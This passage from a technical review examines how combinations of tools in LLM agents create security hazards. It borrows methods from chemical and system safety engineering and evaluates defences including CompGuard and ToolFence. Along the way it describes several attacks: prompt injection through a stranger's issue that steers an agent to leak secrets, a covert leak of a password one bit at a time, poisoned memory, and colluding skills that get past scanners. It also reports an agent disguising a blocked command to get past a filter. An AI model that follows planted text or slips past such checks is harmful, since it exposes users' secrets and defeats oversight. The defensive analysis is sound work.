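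The example agent could leak a secret in a similarly indirect way. Suppose the maintainer has replaced `send_message` with the tool that can post only "tests passed" or "tests failed". Flow tracing shows no path from `read_file` to this tool, because the agent can't choose what the tool posts. But a stranger could use an issue to persuade the agent to save and run a test that reads the database password and passes only if a particular bit is 1. If outsiders can read the posts, each run reveals one bit. A random 16-character password drawn from the 95 printable keyboard characters contains 16 × log₂ 95 ≈ 105 bits, so about 105 runs would reveal all of it without the password ever appearing in the context or in a message.

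A strict non-interference check would catch this leak, but it would also reject nearly every useful agent, because anything in the context can affect anything the model writes later. Once the agent has read a private file, any later reply to a stranger might depend on it. Proving that it doesn't would take an exact description of how the model responds to every input, which nobody has.

### What survives when a model makes the connections

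The conflict matrix carries over best because it does not depend on how permissions are connected. A rule against holding two permissions applies equally whether a programmer, an operating system or a model links them. Kirin's rules work the same way. The drawback is the high rate of false alarms that Elish et al. describe.

COVERT and MR-Droid reduced false alarms by ruling out connections that could not occur. An agent's screener can either assume that all tools connect and accept more false alarms, or infer the connections and miss some of them. In the Android results, most of the errors came from the few connections that developers had not fully specified. Almost no connection in an agent is fully specified, so these results suggest that errors will be more common there.

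An LLM agent can read data as instructions, so hostile text in its context can lead to any call that its tools allow. An Android app that receives a hostile message still follows its own code, which limits what can go wrong. A screener who adapts an older method must therefore treat an input tool such as `read_issues` as a possible source of commands, even if its developer thinks of it as a source of data.

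Differences between models affect confirmation more than detection. When Liu and colleagues confirmed that a pair of apps colluded, the finding held for anyone with those versions installed, whereas a finding that an attack works on an agent holds only for the model and set-up tested.

Older methods for finding software hazards still apply to the parts of an agent that work like ordinary software. If a developer hard-codes the order of some calls, or if one tool reads a file that another writes, the connection exists before the agent runs and these methods can find it.

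| Pattern | What carries over | What must change | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused deputy | The search for a component that acts on one party's request with another's authority | The host must attach authority outside the model | Strong for the hazard, which several working attacks demonstrate. Weak for capabilities as a repair, which rest on argument |
| Android permission leakage | Rules about permissions, applied to combinations | Inferred links must replace declared ones | Fairly strong. The method finds real risks among skills, but most of SkillReact's matches were probably false alarms |
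| Return-oriented programming | The principle that clean parts can form an attack, and the advice to measure what the parts can do | Searches must allow for a model that may refuse, and developers must write down the permitted sequences | Strong for the principle, since most of KnotScryer's chains worked in live tests. The defences carry over only by analogy |
| Conflict matrix | The lookup of forbidden pairs | Rules must cover three or more tools, and a second agent does not count as an independent check | Moderate for the lookup, which SkillReact tested. Xie and colleagues' trials give indirect evidence against relying on a second agent |
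| Feature interaction | The comparison of parts alone and together | Repeated runs must replace proofs | Moderate. Zhang and colleagues found failures in both pairs and triples, but chance may explain some |
| McCullough's result | The warning that separately secure systems may be insecure together | A check would need an exact description of the model's behaviour | Conclusive for the warning, which is a theorem. No practical screen for agents follows from it |

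## Hazard patterns that depend on physical constraints

Concentrated sulfuric acid is stable on its own unless it gets very hot, but mixing it with a caustic solution can burst a tank in seconds. Chemical engineers check for such pairs with a compatibility chart, and SkillReact's table of skill pairs has the same layout. The engineers can also rely on physical constraints, such as the fact that two chemicals react only if they touch, but an agent's tools have no such constraints unless someone builds them in.

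### The chemical compatibility chart

*Can we have Reactive Interactions?*, guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) and its Center for Chemical Process Safety, explains how to chart what happens when materials on a site mix. Both axes list every material on the site, along with contaminants such as water that might leak in. Each box records what happens when the material in that row meets the one in that column. Mixing X into Y counts as the same as mixing Y into X, so the engineer fills in only half the chart.

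The chart leaves out several things that matter:

- the order of mixing, which can be important with strong acids
- how likely the two materials are to meet
- mixtures of three materials, for example where one speeds up a reaction between the other two

AIChE treats the chart as a first step, after which the engineer considers how severe each reaction would be and whether the safeguards are adequate. The pairwise screens for agents have similar gaps, because a leak depends on the order of the calls and the theft by a stranger requires three tools.

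The Chemical Reactivity Worksheet, a free program, predicts how chemicals react together without anyone having to test every pair. It covers more than 6,000 chemicals, which form about 18 million pairs. The program assigns each chemical to reactive groups and predicts the result of mixing two chemicals based on their groups, much as SkillReact predicts a hazard from capability labels. But a chemical's groups are fixed by its molecular structure, whereas a developer can change what a skill does by updating it.

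### HAZOP, FMEA and STPA

Another method engineers use to study how a whole process might go wrong is HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a team brainstorming technique from the 1960s. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that the team uses guide words such as "more", "less" and "reverse" to explore departures from the intended design. For the example agent, the team could ask what would happen if more text passed from `read_file` to `send_message` than the maintainer intended. They would then see that a crash log might carry a password to an outside expert.

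The question assumes that the team knows the intended flow, but an agent's flow isn't fixed until the model chooses its calls. For a similar reason, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, decided against using HAZOP to study a coding agent. They note that HAZOP assumes well-defined points in a process, each with a clear purpose, rather than an adversary.

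In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through a system part by part, asking how each part could fail and what would follow. In the example agent, `send_message` might report an error after the message has gone out, causing the agent to send the message again. But FMEA in this form would miss the leak of the deployment settings, because no tool fails when the leak happens.

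Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend FMEA to cover an agent's behavior. One row of their table lists unsafe actions as a failure mode, with causes such as excess permissions and controls such as an independent check before each action. A row like this prompts the analyst to look for unsafe actions, but it doesn't show which combinations of tools cause them.

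System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a matter of control. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, gives four steps: define the losses and hazards, model who controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out how each could come about. An unsafe control action is a command, or a missing command, that could lead to a hazard. The question for the example agent could be: when would it be unsafe to call `run_tests`, or not to call it? The four standard types of unsafe control action suggest different answers:

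| Type | Example with `run_tests` |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't act | The agent saves a faulty fix and reports success without testing it |
| The controller acts | The agent starts tests that contain a stranger's code |
| The action comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent runs the tests before saving the fix, so the result describes the old code |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The host ends the run before the tests have deleted a temporary password |

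Forbidden pairs cover only the second row. They mark dangerous abilities, so they can't show that an agent left out a necessary step.

### The limits that software lacks

In *System Safety in Computer-Controlled Automotive Systems*, Leveson argues that nature limits how complex a mechanical system can become, while software designers must impose such limits themselves. She calls this the "curse of flexibility". Adding a feature to a program is easy, and there is no clear point at which the program becomes too complex to trust.

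Accidents can happen even when every part does what its designers specified. In one of Leveson's examples, a test pilot on the runway told an F-16's computer to raise the landing gear, and it did. The software did not check whether the aircraft's weight was on its wheels. The agent's leak is similar, since each tool carries out a valid call.

An engineer who borrows a hazard pattern from a chemical plant or a machine needs to know which physical limit the pattern depends on and whether the agent's host can enforce a substitute for that limit.

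### Contact and distance

The simplest hazard pattern in a chemical store is two incompatible materials stored close enough to come into contact. Engineers can remove the hazard by keeping them apart. *System safety* (2018) gives the example of nuclear plants, where a chain reaction can start if too much radioactive solution collects in one place. A plant can store the solution in containers that cannot physically come close to each other, which is safer than relying on training and supervision.

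An agent's tools have no such distance between them because, as the union rule assumes, the model can pass text from any tool to any other.

A network block is a fairly good substitute for physical distance. If the host gives the test program no network access, hostile test code can't send data out directly, whatever the model decides. However, the maintainer still has to look for indirect routes. AIChE warns engineers that chemicals can also mix in the waste system or sewer. Similarly, in Gandhi and colleagues' example, one skill left login keys in a shared folder and another uploaded them.

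### Quantity and dilution

Many physical hazards depend on how much material is in one place. A small spill into a large tank may be harmless where a full drum would be dangerous. This pattern has exceptions even in chemistry. AIChE warns against dismissing small amounts of a material, since copper and acetylene can form compounds that explode when struck and are dangerous even in very small amounts. Dilution can also be hazardous, because the heat it releases can build up pressure in a closed vessel.

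A leaked 16-character password does as much damage at the end of a long log as it does alone, and a person reading the log is less likely to notice it. Similarly, one hostile issue among a thousand harmless ones can be enough to steer the agent.

A quota helps when the harm grows with the amount of data. If the host limits outgoing messages to a total of 1 megabyte a day, copying a 1-gigabyte customer database would take about 1,000 days, but a password would fit in the first message.

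A much tighter limit can protect even a password. The tests that leak one bit at a time through public "passed" or "failed" posts need about 105 posts to reveal a random password. If the host makes exactly one such post an hour, at a fixed time, and the maintainer changes the password every day, an outsider can learn at most 24 bits of each password through the posts.

### Conservation

Moving a material doesn't create more of it, so plant operators can detect a leak or theft by comparing what came in with what is left. If a tank should hold 1,000 litres of solvent but holds 990, they can look for the missing 10. A reaction also stops when one of its ingredients runs out.

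Neither pattern applies to data. After the agent sends the deployment settings to a stranger, the file on the maintainer's machine is unchanged, so counting files would not reveal the theft. Reading the stranger's issue doesn't use it up, so it can affect every session in which the agent reads it until someone removes it.

Designers can limit how much some things in software can be used, for example with a login code that works once or a budget for payments. Payments can also be checked against the sender's account balance, because each payment lowers it. These measures protect access and funds, but they don't protect information. Changing a stolen password makes every copy of it useless, but nothing comparable works for the salary and travel plans that leaked in the GitHub demonstration.

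### Limited speed of spread

A reactor may overheat slowly enough for an alarm to sound and an operator to cool it. This pattern of slow, interruptible build-up requires the harm to spread more slowly than people can react. Leveson calls the opposite condition tight coupling, in which a disturbance in one part quickly reaches others.

Carlucci and colleagues found this problem when they analysed a coding agent at an imaginary AI company, based on public documents. The company's safety team could shut the agent down, but the command might arrive after the agent had done harm, because the team had learned of the problem too late or taken too long to decide. The researchers also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay could keep up with an agent's actions.

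A rate limit gives more time to intervene if the harm builds up over many actions. An agent that sends one message every two seconds can send 900 in 30 minutes, while a limit of four an hour cuts this to two. A rate limit doesn't protect a password that leaks in the first message. For that, the host could hold each outgoing message for longer than the monitor takes to check it, which would allow time to intervene but slow the agent's work.

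### Continuity

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) explained why he thought nobody could trust the software for a proposed American missile defence. Traditional engineering relies on continuous functions, in which a small change in input causes a correspondingly small change in output, so a system has no hidden surprises within its normal operating range.

This lets engineers use a few tests to rule out a familiar pattern, a dangerous value between two safe ones. Suppose the pressure p in a steam vessel changes by at most L bar per degree. If an engineer measures it at temperatures a and b, then at every temperature in between,

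p ≤ (p(a) + p(b) + L(b − a)) ÷ 2

With 2.0 bar at 120 °C, 2.7 bar at 130 °C and L = 0.1, the pressure between those temperatures can't exceed 2.85 bar.

No such bound applies to an agent's tool calls. Changing one character in an address can send a message to a different person. Two harmless test runs therefore don't guarantee that a third, with slightly different wording, will be harmless. In *ChainFuzzer*'s tests, for instance, varied texts often succeeded where the original attack had failed. A language model's calculations are largely continuous, but it reads and writes separate tokens, and a tiny change in them can change which token it chooses.

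Parnas notes that engineers can do without continuity if a system has few enough states to test them all. Most software has far too many. Leveson reports that her group's model of the logic in an aircraft collision-avoidance system had about 10⁴⁰ states. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10²³ years.

Quotas and rate limits can't restore continuity, because they don't make similar inputs produce similar calls. But a designer can reduce the number of possible calls. If `send_message` can post only two fixed messages to three approved addresses, the maintainer can check all six combinations. The model may still choose the wrong one, but the maintainer knows the worst the model can do with that tool alone.

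### Wear and failure rates

Physical parts wear out, often at rates that engineers can measure. If two pumps fail independently, engineers can multiply their failure rates to estimate how often both will be broken at once. Such estimates can be wrong even for hardware. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes aircraft batteries whose manufacturer had calculated that a certain kind of failure would happen once in 10 million flight hours, but two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

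Software doesn't wear out. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (Dobi, Gleirscher and colleagues, 2015) attributes most software faults to unsuitable requirements or to mistakes in implementing them. A second copy of a program therefore has the same faults. Agents that share a model have this problem too, and Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which such agents tended to fail together.

An analyst can still estimate an agent's failure rate by recording how much it was used. Three leaks in 100 messages is a rate 1,000 times higher than three in 100,000. But failures may depend on one another, which the rate alone doesn't show. Pan and colleagues studied how often self-driving test cars left autonomous mode per mile driven. Waymo's rate appeared to fall slightly over time, but the monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were random and independent. After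 allowing for this, they could no longer distinguish the trend from zero.

Keeping the agent's version fixed restores part of the pattern. If the agent makes 3,000 independent calls without a leak, the maintainer can be about 95% confident that the leak rate is below 0.1% for similar calls. A daily quota of 100 calls would then keep the chance of a leak on any one day below about 10%. But the estimate is of little use against an attacker, who looks for inputs that cause leaks.

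### Whether STPA transfers better

Leveson and Thomas argue that older methods such as FMEA and HAZOP depend on breaking a system into parts. This works if each part behaves the same way alone as it does in the system, and if an analyst can examine interactions two at a time. The second condition fails for the theft that needs three tools.

STPA needs neither condition. It models controllers that give commands and receive feedback, which describes an agent as well as a reactor. It also covers cases where a controller has wrong information about what it controls. Leveson and Thomas cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose software misread signals from the landing legs as a touchdown and turned off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Thomas (2024), in a later version of *STPA Introduction*, traces this kind of error to the controller's "process model", its picture of the thing it controls. An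 agent's context plays a similar role, and an issue filed by a stranger can put false information in it.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a calendar agent whose three tools list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting, as the user wants, but mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues, leaking private information without any attacker being involved.

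The researchers started from what each person affected by the agent values, such as privacy or prompt notice of changes, and worked out how the agent could violate it. This led to two rules:

- An email must not contain information that is private to someone other than the recipient, unless the user approves.
- After changing an event, the agent must immediately email each person attending it.

The second rule guards against an omission, which a list of forbidden pairs would miss. Doshi and colleagues then used Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for violations, to examine all possible runs up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings under them. This result applies to the model rather than a working agent, and it depends on correct privacy labels. If a label marked the treatment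 as public, the rule would let the agent mention it.

The study by Carlucci and colleagues covers people and procedures as well as tools. Besides the late shutdown, they found that public safety frameworks named someone who could expand an AI system's deployment, but nobody with matching authority to restrict it. They also used FRAM, a related method that traces how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to a hazard. The FRAM analysis suggested that a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may end up checking the explanation instead of the code. They lacked operational data, so could not confirm that any of these hazards occurs in practice. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls.

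Sources disagree about how much effort STPA takes. Leveson and Thomas report in their handbook that in every comparison, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found and more, and took less time and money. However, Leveson developed the method, and the handbook refers readers to workshop presentations for the evidence. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and unsuited to rapid development. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) warns that the number of items to record can grow exponentially.

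The basic list of questions grows slowly as tools are added. With four types of unsafe action for each tool, the example agent needs 20 questions, and an agent with 100 tools needs 400, compared with 4,950 pairs. But to answer even one question, the analyst has to imagine what else the agent might have read or done, and so still has to consider the combinations that a pair screen lists explicitly.

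Language models can do some of this work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type. A model then fills in each slot or explains why it doesn't apply. This ensures that the model responds to every combination, though its answers may still be wrong. With models from five vendors, the program listed 45–183 unsafe control actions per system.

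The quality of the analysis depends on the model. When the researchers had the program analyse its own design, a strong pair of models identified all eight principles the researchers had derived for governing such tools, while a weaker pair identified three. These scores are rough, because the researchers counted a principle as found if certain wording appeared in the output.

None of these studies compared STPA with HAZOP, FMEA or a pair screen on the same agent, so the case that STPA transfers better rests mainly on the argument about control. That argument is convincing for omissions and bad timing, which pair screens can't represent. For a large collection of skills, a pair screen is still more practical because a computer can run it in seconds. The maintainer of a single agent could use STPA to write rules for the few tools that can do serious damage.

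### Agents that operate equipment

Physical patterns also apply when an agent controls equipment. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could monitor another agent and stop it before it did harm. The benchmark has 1,139 simulated tasks, some digital and some physical. In one, an agent sets an autoclave, a pressurised steam steriliser, to 260 °F (about 127 °C), above the limit in that scenario. The text never states that this is dangerous, but it describes a rapidly moving pressure gauge and the sounds of expanding metal.

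GPT-4o flagged that the equipment might overload. Llama-3.1-8B flagged a chemical hazard, apparently because the autoclave was in a laboratory. Detecting the real danger requires knowing that heating a closed container raises the pressure inside it. A screen that labels tools only as reading, writing or sending would miss that danger.

Each task has a window for stopping the agent, which opens at the first sign of risk and closes just before the harm becomes irreversible. The best of the 16 models, GPT-4o, stopped the agent within this window and named the right type of danger in 40.74% of tasks. It stopped the agent too early in 31.08% of tasks and too late in 0.70%. The remaining 27.48% include tasks in which it stopped the agent for the wrong reason, and probably also tasks in which it never stopped the agent.

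The tested models are well behind the current frontier, so newer ones may do better. Every task contains a hazard, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often a monitor would interrupt a safe task. The benchmark also measures time in conversation turns rather than minutes, so it can't show whether a monitor would be fast enough for a real autoclave.

*PASTABench* also includes a simulated tool that takes the names of two chemicals and returns whether they are compatible and what reaction might occur. It has no inputs for quantity, temperature, order of mixing or a third chemical. An agent that treats a favourable answer as permission to mix the two could therefore make a mistake that engineers who use compatibility charts know to avoid.

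A designer can combine physical and software limits on real equipment. An autoclave takes time to heat, and a relief valve can release steam at a set pressure whatever the agent does. But these physical limits apply to each machine separately. If one agent controls 100 autoclaves, it can send the same wrong setting to all of them almost at once, so the host should also limit how many the agent can change before a person checks the first.

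## Acting on a flagged combination and screening again after changes

When a test confirms that a stranger could steal the deployment settings, the maintainer has to change how the tools work together, because no single tool is faulty. The theft takes three steps: a stranger's issue enters the context, the agent opens the settings with `read_file`, and the agent posts them with `send_message`. Blocking any one step stops the theft but also blocks some useful work.

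| Remedy | Step it breaks | Useful work lost | How the hazard can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove `send_message` | Posting the settings | The maintainer sends every message by hand | A test sends data over the network, or someone installs another messaging tool |
| Give `read_issues` to a separate agent with its own context | The stranger's text reaching an agent that can open private files | The agent that fixes the crash sees only part of the bug report | A summary, shared file or shared memory carries the instruction across |
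| Limit `read_file` to the source code folder | Opening the settings | The agent can't find a crash caused by a wrong setting | Another tool copies the settings into that folder |
| Track private data and block it from leaving | Posting the settings | False alarms stop some harmless messages | The tracker fails to recognise the data as private |
| Ask the maintainer before each message | Posting the settings | The maintainer's time | The maintainer approves without reading |

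The best tool to remove depends on which other hazards the agent has. `read_issues` belongs to both of the example agent's minimal unsafe triples, so removing it would stop both the theft and the attack that runs hostile code. But the agent could no longer work on bug reports, and it could still leak a password by accident. Removing `send_message` would stop most accidental leaks but not the code attack.

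Even when separation works, it can block useful content. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) points out that an agent cut off from all outside content will ignore a genuine approval that comes from outside. The maintainer's agent could likewise miss a correct fix that a stranger had posted in an issue.

### Approval that the host enforces

A skill can include an instruction to ask the user before sending anything, but planted text may cause the agent to skip that step. The host can enforce approval more reliably by blocking the call until the user agrees.

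Gandhi and colleagues encountered this difference when they looked for a safer Slack skill. Combined with their conversation-history skill, the existing one could post a stranger's message. They considered eight replacements. Three had no approval step, one offered an optional review of drafts, two only instructed the agent to ask, and one didn't work with the user's agent. The last, published by Slack, sent messages through an MCP tool with its own permission setting, so the user could require approval for Slack messages without approving every other command.

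They also tried to test remedies for all 55 of their confirmed findings, only two of which involved combinations. The remedies included replacing a skill, editing its instructions or code, and changing the host's settings. For 47 findings, the remedy stopped the attack in all three trials and the agent could still do its ordinary task. For six, the remedy gave partial protection, and the researchers couldn't test remedies for the other two.

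Three trials can easily miss an attack that works only occasionally, but the researchers also required evidence that the remedy had taken effect. A bigger limitation is that they played the user, refusing approval for each attack and granting it for each ordinary task. A real user who sees many requests may approve some attacks and refuse some ordinary tasks.

### Planted text in other contexts and later sessions

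Dividing work between agents helps only if they have separate contexts. *When Child Inherits* (2026) shows that an agent that gives a helper a full copy of its context also passes on any planted text, which can then spread to the helper's own helpers. Starting the helper with a short, specific prompt gives partial protection, since the planted text spreads only if the prompt includes it. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) note in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that agents forward, summarise and store one another's messages, so one compromised agent can affect many.

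Memory can carry planted text into later sessions. *AgentCanary* (2026) put hazards into agents' saved memory and then gave the agents harmless tasks. GPT-5.4 completed 77.9% of the tasks, but its rate of unsafe outcomes was 38.5%. Agents can also leave text for later sessions in ordinary files, so switching memory off does not fully remove the risk. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends that agents act on stored text only if something in the current context justifies it.

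If the maintainer disconnects `send_message` after an attack, the stranger's instruction may still be in a saved conversation or a project file. The maintainer should look for it there before connecting another messaging tool.

### CompGuard

Shah and Kathrotia built CompGuard, a defence for coding agents that combines several of these remedies. Each tool has a contract that lists the files, network domains and environment variables it may use. When the agent calls a tool, a supervisor program starts a new process with only that tool's permissions and ends the process when the call finishes. Only one tool has permissions at a time, so a messaging tool can't use the file access of the tool that ran before it.

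Even with this restriction, one tool can leave a secret in the context or in a file for the next, so CompGuard also tracks where data came from. It marks a setting as confidential if its name contains a word such as "key" or "password", or if its value looks random. The supervisor removes confidential values from a tool's output before the text enters the context. It also blocks outgoing messages that contain data derived from them. A message can leave only if the user asked for something to be reported externally and the destination is in the tool's contract.

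In the example, the agent could open the settings if the `read_file` contract allowed it, but the database password would not enter the context. If another tool had saved the password in a file, the check on outgoing messages should still stop `send_message` from posting it.

Linux enforces the limits on files and network connections. This matters because a program that checks only the text of a command can't reliably predict what a script will do. Shah and Kathrotia tested such a text filter without those limits. It nearly eliminated attacks that store a script for Git to run later, but it didn't help against command injection, which succeeded in 19 of 30 tasks with the filter and 17 of the same 30 without any defence. When the filter blocked a command, the model often disguised it and tried again.

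The full benchmark has 560 tasks, of which 360 are attacks from the eight hazard classes and 200 are ordinary jobs. Across 354 completed attack trials per model, the success rates were:

| Model | Without CompGuard | With CompGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.4% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84.5% | 0.0% |

The remaining successes were minor. In one, 18 bytes of a fake secret reached a listener on the same machine before CompGuard stopped the process.

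CompGuard did not reduce the agent's usefulness in these tests. Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 98 of 100 ordinary programming tasks with CompGuard and 91 without it. The unprotected agent ran out of turns in nine tasks, and Shah and Kathrotia suggest that CompGuard's immediate refusals ended unproductive attempts early. Both failures with CompGuard were false alarms, in which a script posted a certificate that looked like a random secret. Marking whole files as confidential, rather than single values, had caused false alarms in 10% of tasks. In the other 100 ordinary tasks, which involved diagnosing faults in cloud services, CompGuard wrongly blocked none of the 615 tool calls.

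The same people designed the defence and the benchmark, and the two suit each other. The leak tests used random strings as fake secrets, which CompGuard is built to recognise. The salary and travel plans in the GitHub demonstration don't look random, so CompGuard might not mark them as confidential. CompGuard also requires a person's approval for changes to automated builds and Git scripts. None of the 200 ordinary jobs triggered such a request, so the tests don't measure how much those approvals would burden a developer who often makes such changes.

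### ToolFence

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) sets permissions for each task, whereas a CompGuard contract stays the same across tasks. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the user's request and a trusted list of tools, but no outside content. It writes down which tools the task needs, how often the agent may use them, and where sensitive values such as a recipient's address may come from. A fixed program then checks every call against these permissions. If the agent needs a tool that the first model left out, a separate model decides whether to allow it. A tool's output can supply a value for a call but can't grant a permission.

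If the maintainer asks for a summary of new issues, the permissions should include `read_issues` but not `read_file` or `send_message`. The theft would then fail when the agent tried to open the settings. If the maintainer asks the agent to send a crash log to a particular address, a stranger's issue can't change that address.

However, ToolFence can't verify that information from a permitted source is true. If the maintainer asks the agent to send the log to the security contact named in an issue, a false address planted there would pass the check.

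Li, Cao and Xiao compared ToolFence with other defences on four benchmarks. The table gives the results for two of them with the model Qwen3-max. AgentDojo contains planted instructions, while AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps.

| Defence | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | Ordinary AgentDojo tasks solved | AgentLAB attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 66.3% | 76.3% |
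| Tool Filter, which restricts the agent's tools | 1.5% | 48.3% | 40.4% |
| CaMeL, which isolates planning from untrusted data | 0.0% | 43.1% | 35.2% |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 64.3% | 29.4% |

Results for Tool Filter and CaMeL give a rough idea of how much removing tools or separating contexts hampers an agent. With either defense, the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks was at least 18 percentage points lower than with no defense, while with ToolFence it was only two points lower. The agent took 1.63 times as long with ToolFence as with no defense, compared with 12.95 times as long with CaMeL.

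ToolFence still let through 29.4% of the AgentLAB attacks. These attacks place false information in several records, so the harmful action looks necessary to the task and the reviewing model may approve it. As with CompGuard, the designers ran the tests themselves, although they used existing benchmarks.

ToolFence's figures can't be compared directly with CompGuard's because the attacks and models were different. Once ToolFence permits a call to `run_tests`, it doesn't control what the test code does, whereas CompGuard limits which files and network addresses the code can reach. But CompGuard only checks whether a tool may contact a destination, not whether the user chose that recipient for the task. A host could use both, with ToolFence checking each call and CompGuard confining the code that the call starts.

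### Adding a tool

A sixth tool would form five new pairs with the example agent's existing tools. The maintainer needs to check only those five, because the ten old pairs haven't changed. When a user adds a tool to an agent that has 100, there are 100 new pairs to check, compared with 5,050 if every pair is checked again. The same tool also adds 4,950 new triples. A screener can avoid listing these by computing the closure of the enlarged tool set, then tracing which forbidden outcomes depend on the new tool.

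The install-time checker in *When Safe Skills Collide* takes under a millisecond even against the paper's full collection of skills, although the time for its pairwise check grows in proportion to the number installed. People take much longer to review the results. At the collection's candidate rate of 22.25%, adding a skill to 20 others would flag four or five pairs on average. If a person spent ten minutes on each pair, the review would take about 45 minutes.

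Checking a new skill against the installed ones also helps against attackers who split a harmful task between several skills. *ColluSkill* (Zeng, Qin and colleagues, 2026) built such attacks and refined them using feedback from scanners that examine one skill at a time. The attacks got past six of these scanners 96.0% of the time on average. The paper's own scanner, ChainGuard, which also considers the installed skills, missed 22.5% of the attacks and let 99.5% of harmless workflows through.

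Removing a tool can't create a new combination, so it usually needs no new screen. The exception is a tool that acted as a safeguard, such as one that removed passwords from outgoing text.

### Changes after installation

A tool can also change after the user has approved it. The simplest precaution is to save a hash (a short fingerprint) of each tool's description and check it against the current description whenever the agent connects. *ClawGuard* (2026) does something similar for skills, inspecting each version once and treating any modified skill as new. A tool that screens combinations also has to recheck the modified skill against all the others.

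The host must get the tool descriptions from the servers themselves. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 72,606 version records in the public MCP registry and found that none included tool definitions, because the registry's format has no field for them. A user who watches only the registry would therefore miss an altered tool.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the public registry entries of 19,099 servers for 89 days. Within 30 days, 3.3% changed their short description and 11.9% changed some part of their entry. If changes are independent, a user with five randomly chosen servers has about a 47% chance that at least one entry will change in a month. Many of these changes may have no effect on security, and a tool can change without its entry changing.

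Bharti recommends rechecking a description when its hash changes and checking the whole registry periodically. Bharti found that rechecking only the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions changed next, and would miss new servers entirely.

A matching hash doesn't guarantee that the tool behaves as before, since its code can change while its description stays the same (*When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, 2026). *ProbeID* (2026) therefore tests a tool's behaviour when the agent is about to use it. In an experiment where tools changed after approval, this cut the share of corrupted calls from 6.3% to 1.7%. But the agent completed only 9 of 16 tasks, compared with 15 without the check, so testing this often may be worthwhile only for tools that can do serious damage.

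Changes can also come from components that the user never chose. *Skills Are Not Islands* (2026) analysed 1.43 million skills and found that a skill can depend on risky packages or services that aren't listed in its own files. It recommends recording the exact components each skill uses, so that a change in any of them can trigger a new check.

### Wider permissions and new models

Widening a tool's permissions can create a hazard even if the set of tools stays the same. If the maintainer lets `read_file` open the whole home folder instead of just the project, the tool keeps its file-read label, so SkillReact's rules would give the same result as before. The screener should therefore recheck every combination that includes `read_file`, considering which files it can now open. The same applies when a user stops requiring approval for a tool.

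Agents that revise their own tools and prompts, like those in the harness study by Zhang and colleagues, may change too often for a person to start each screening. In that case, the host should run the screening automatically before it applies each update.

The flags remain valid when the model changes, but new live tests are needed, including tests of any remedy that relies on a model's judgement. With ToolFence in place, for example, AgentLAB attacks succeeded 20.1% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini and 38.3% against Llama 3.3 70B.
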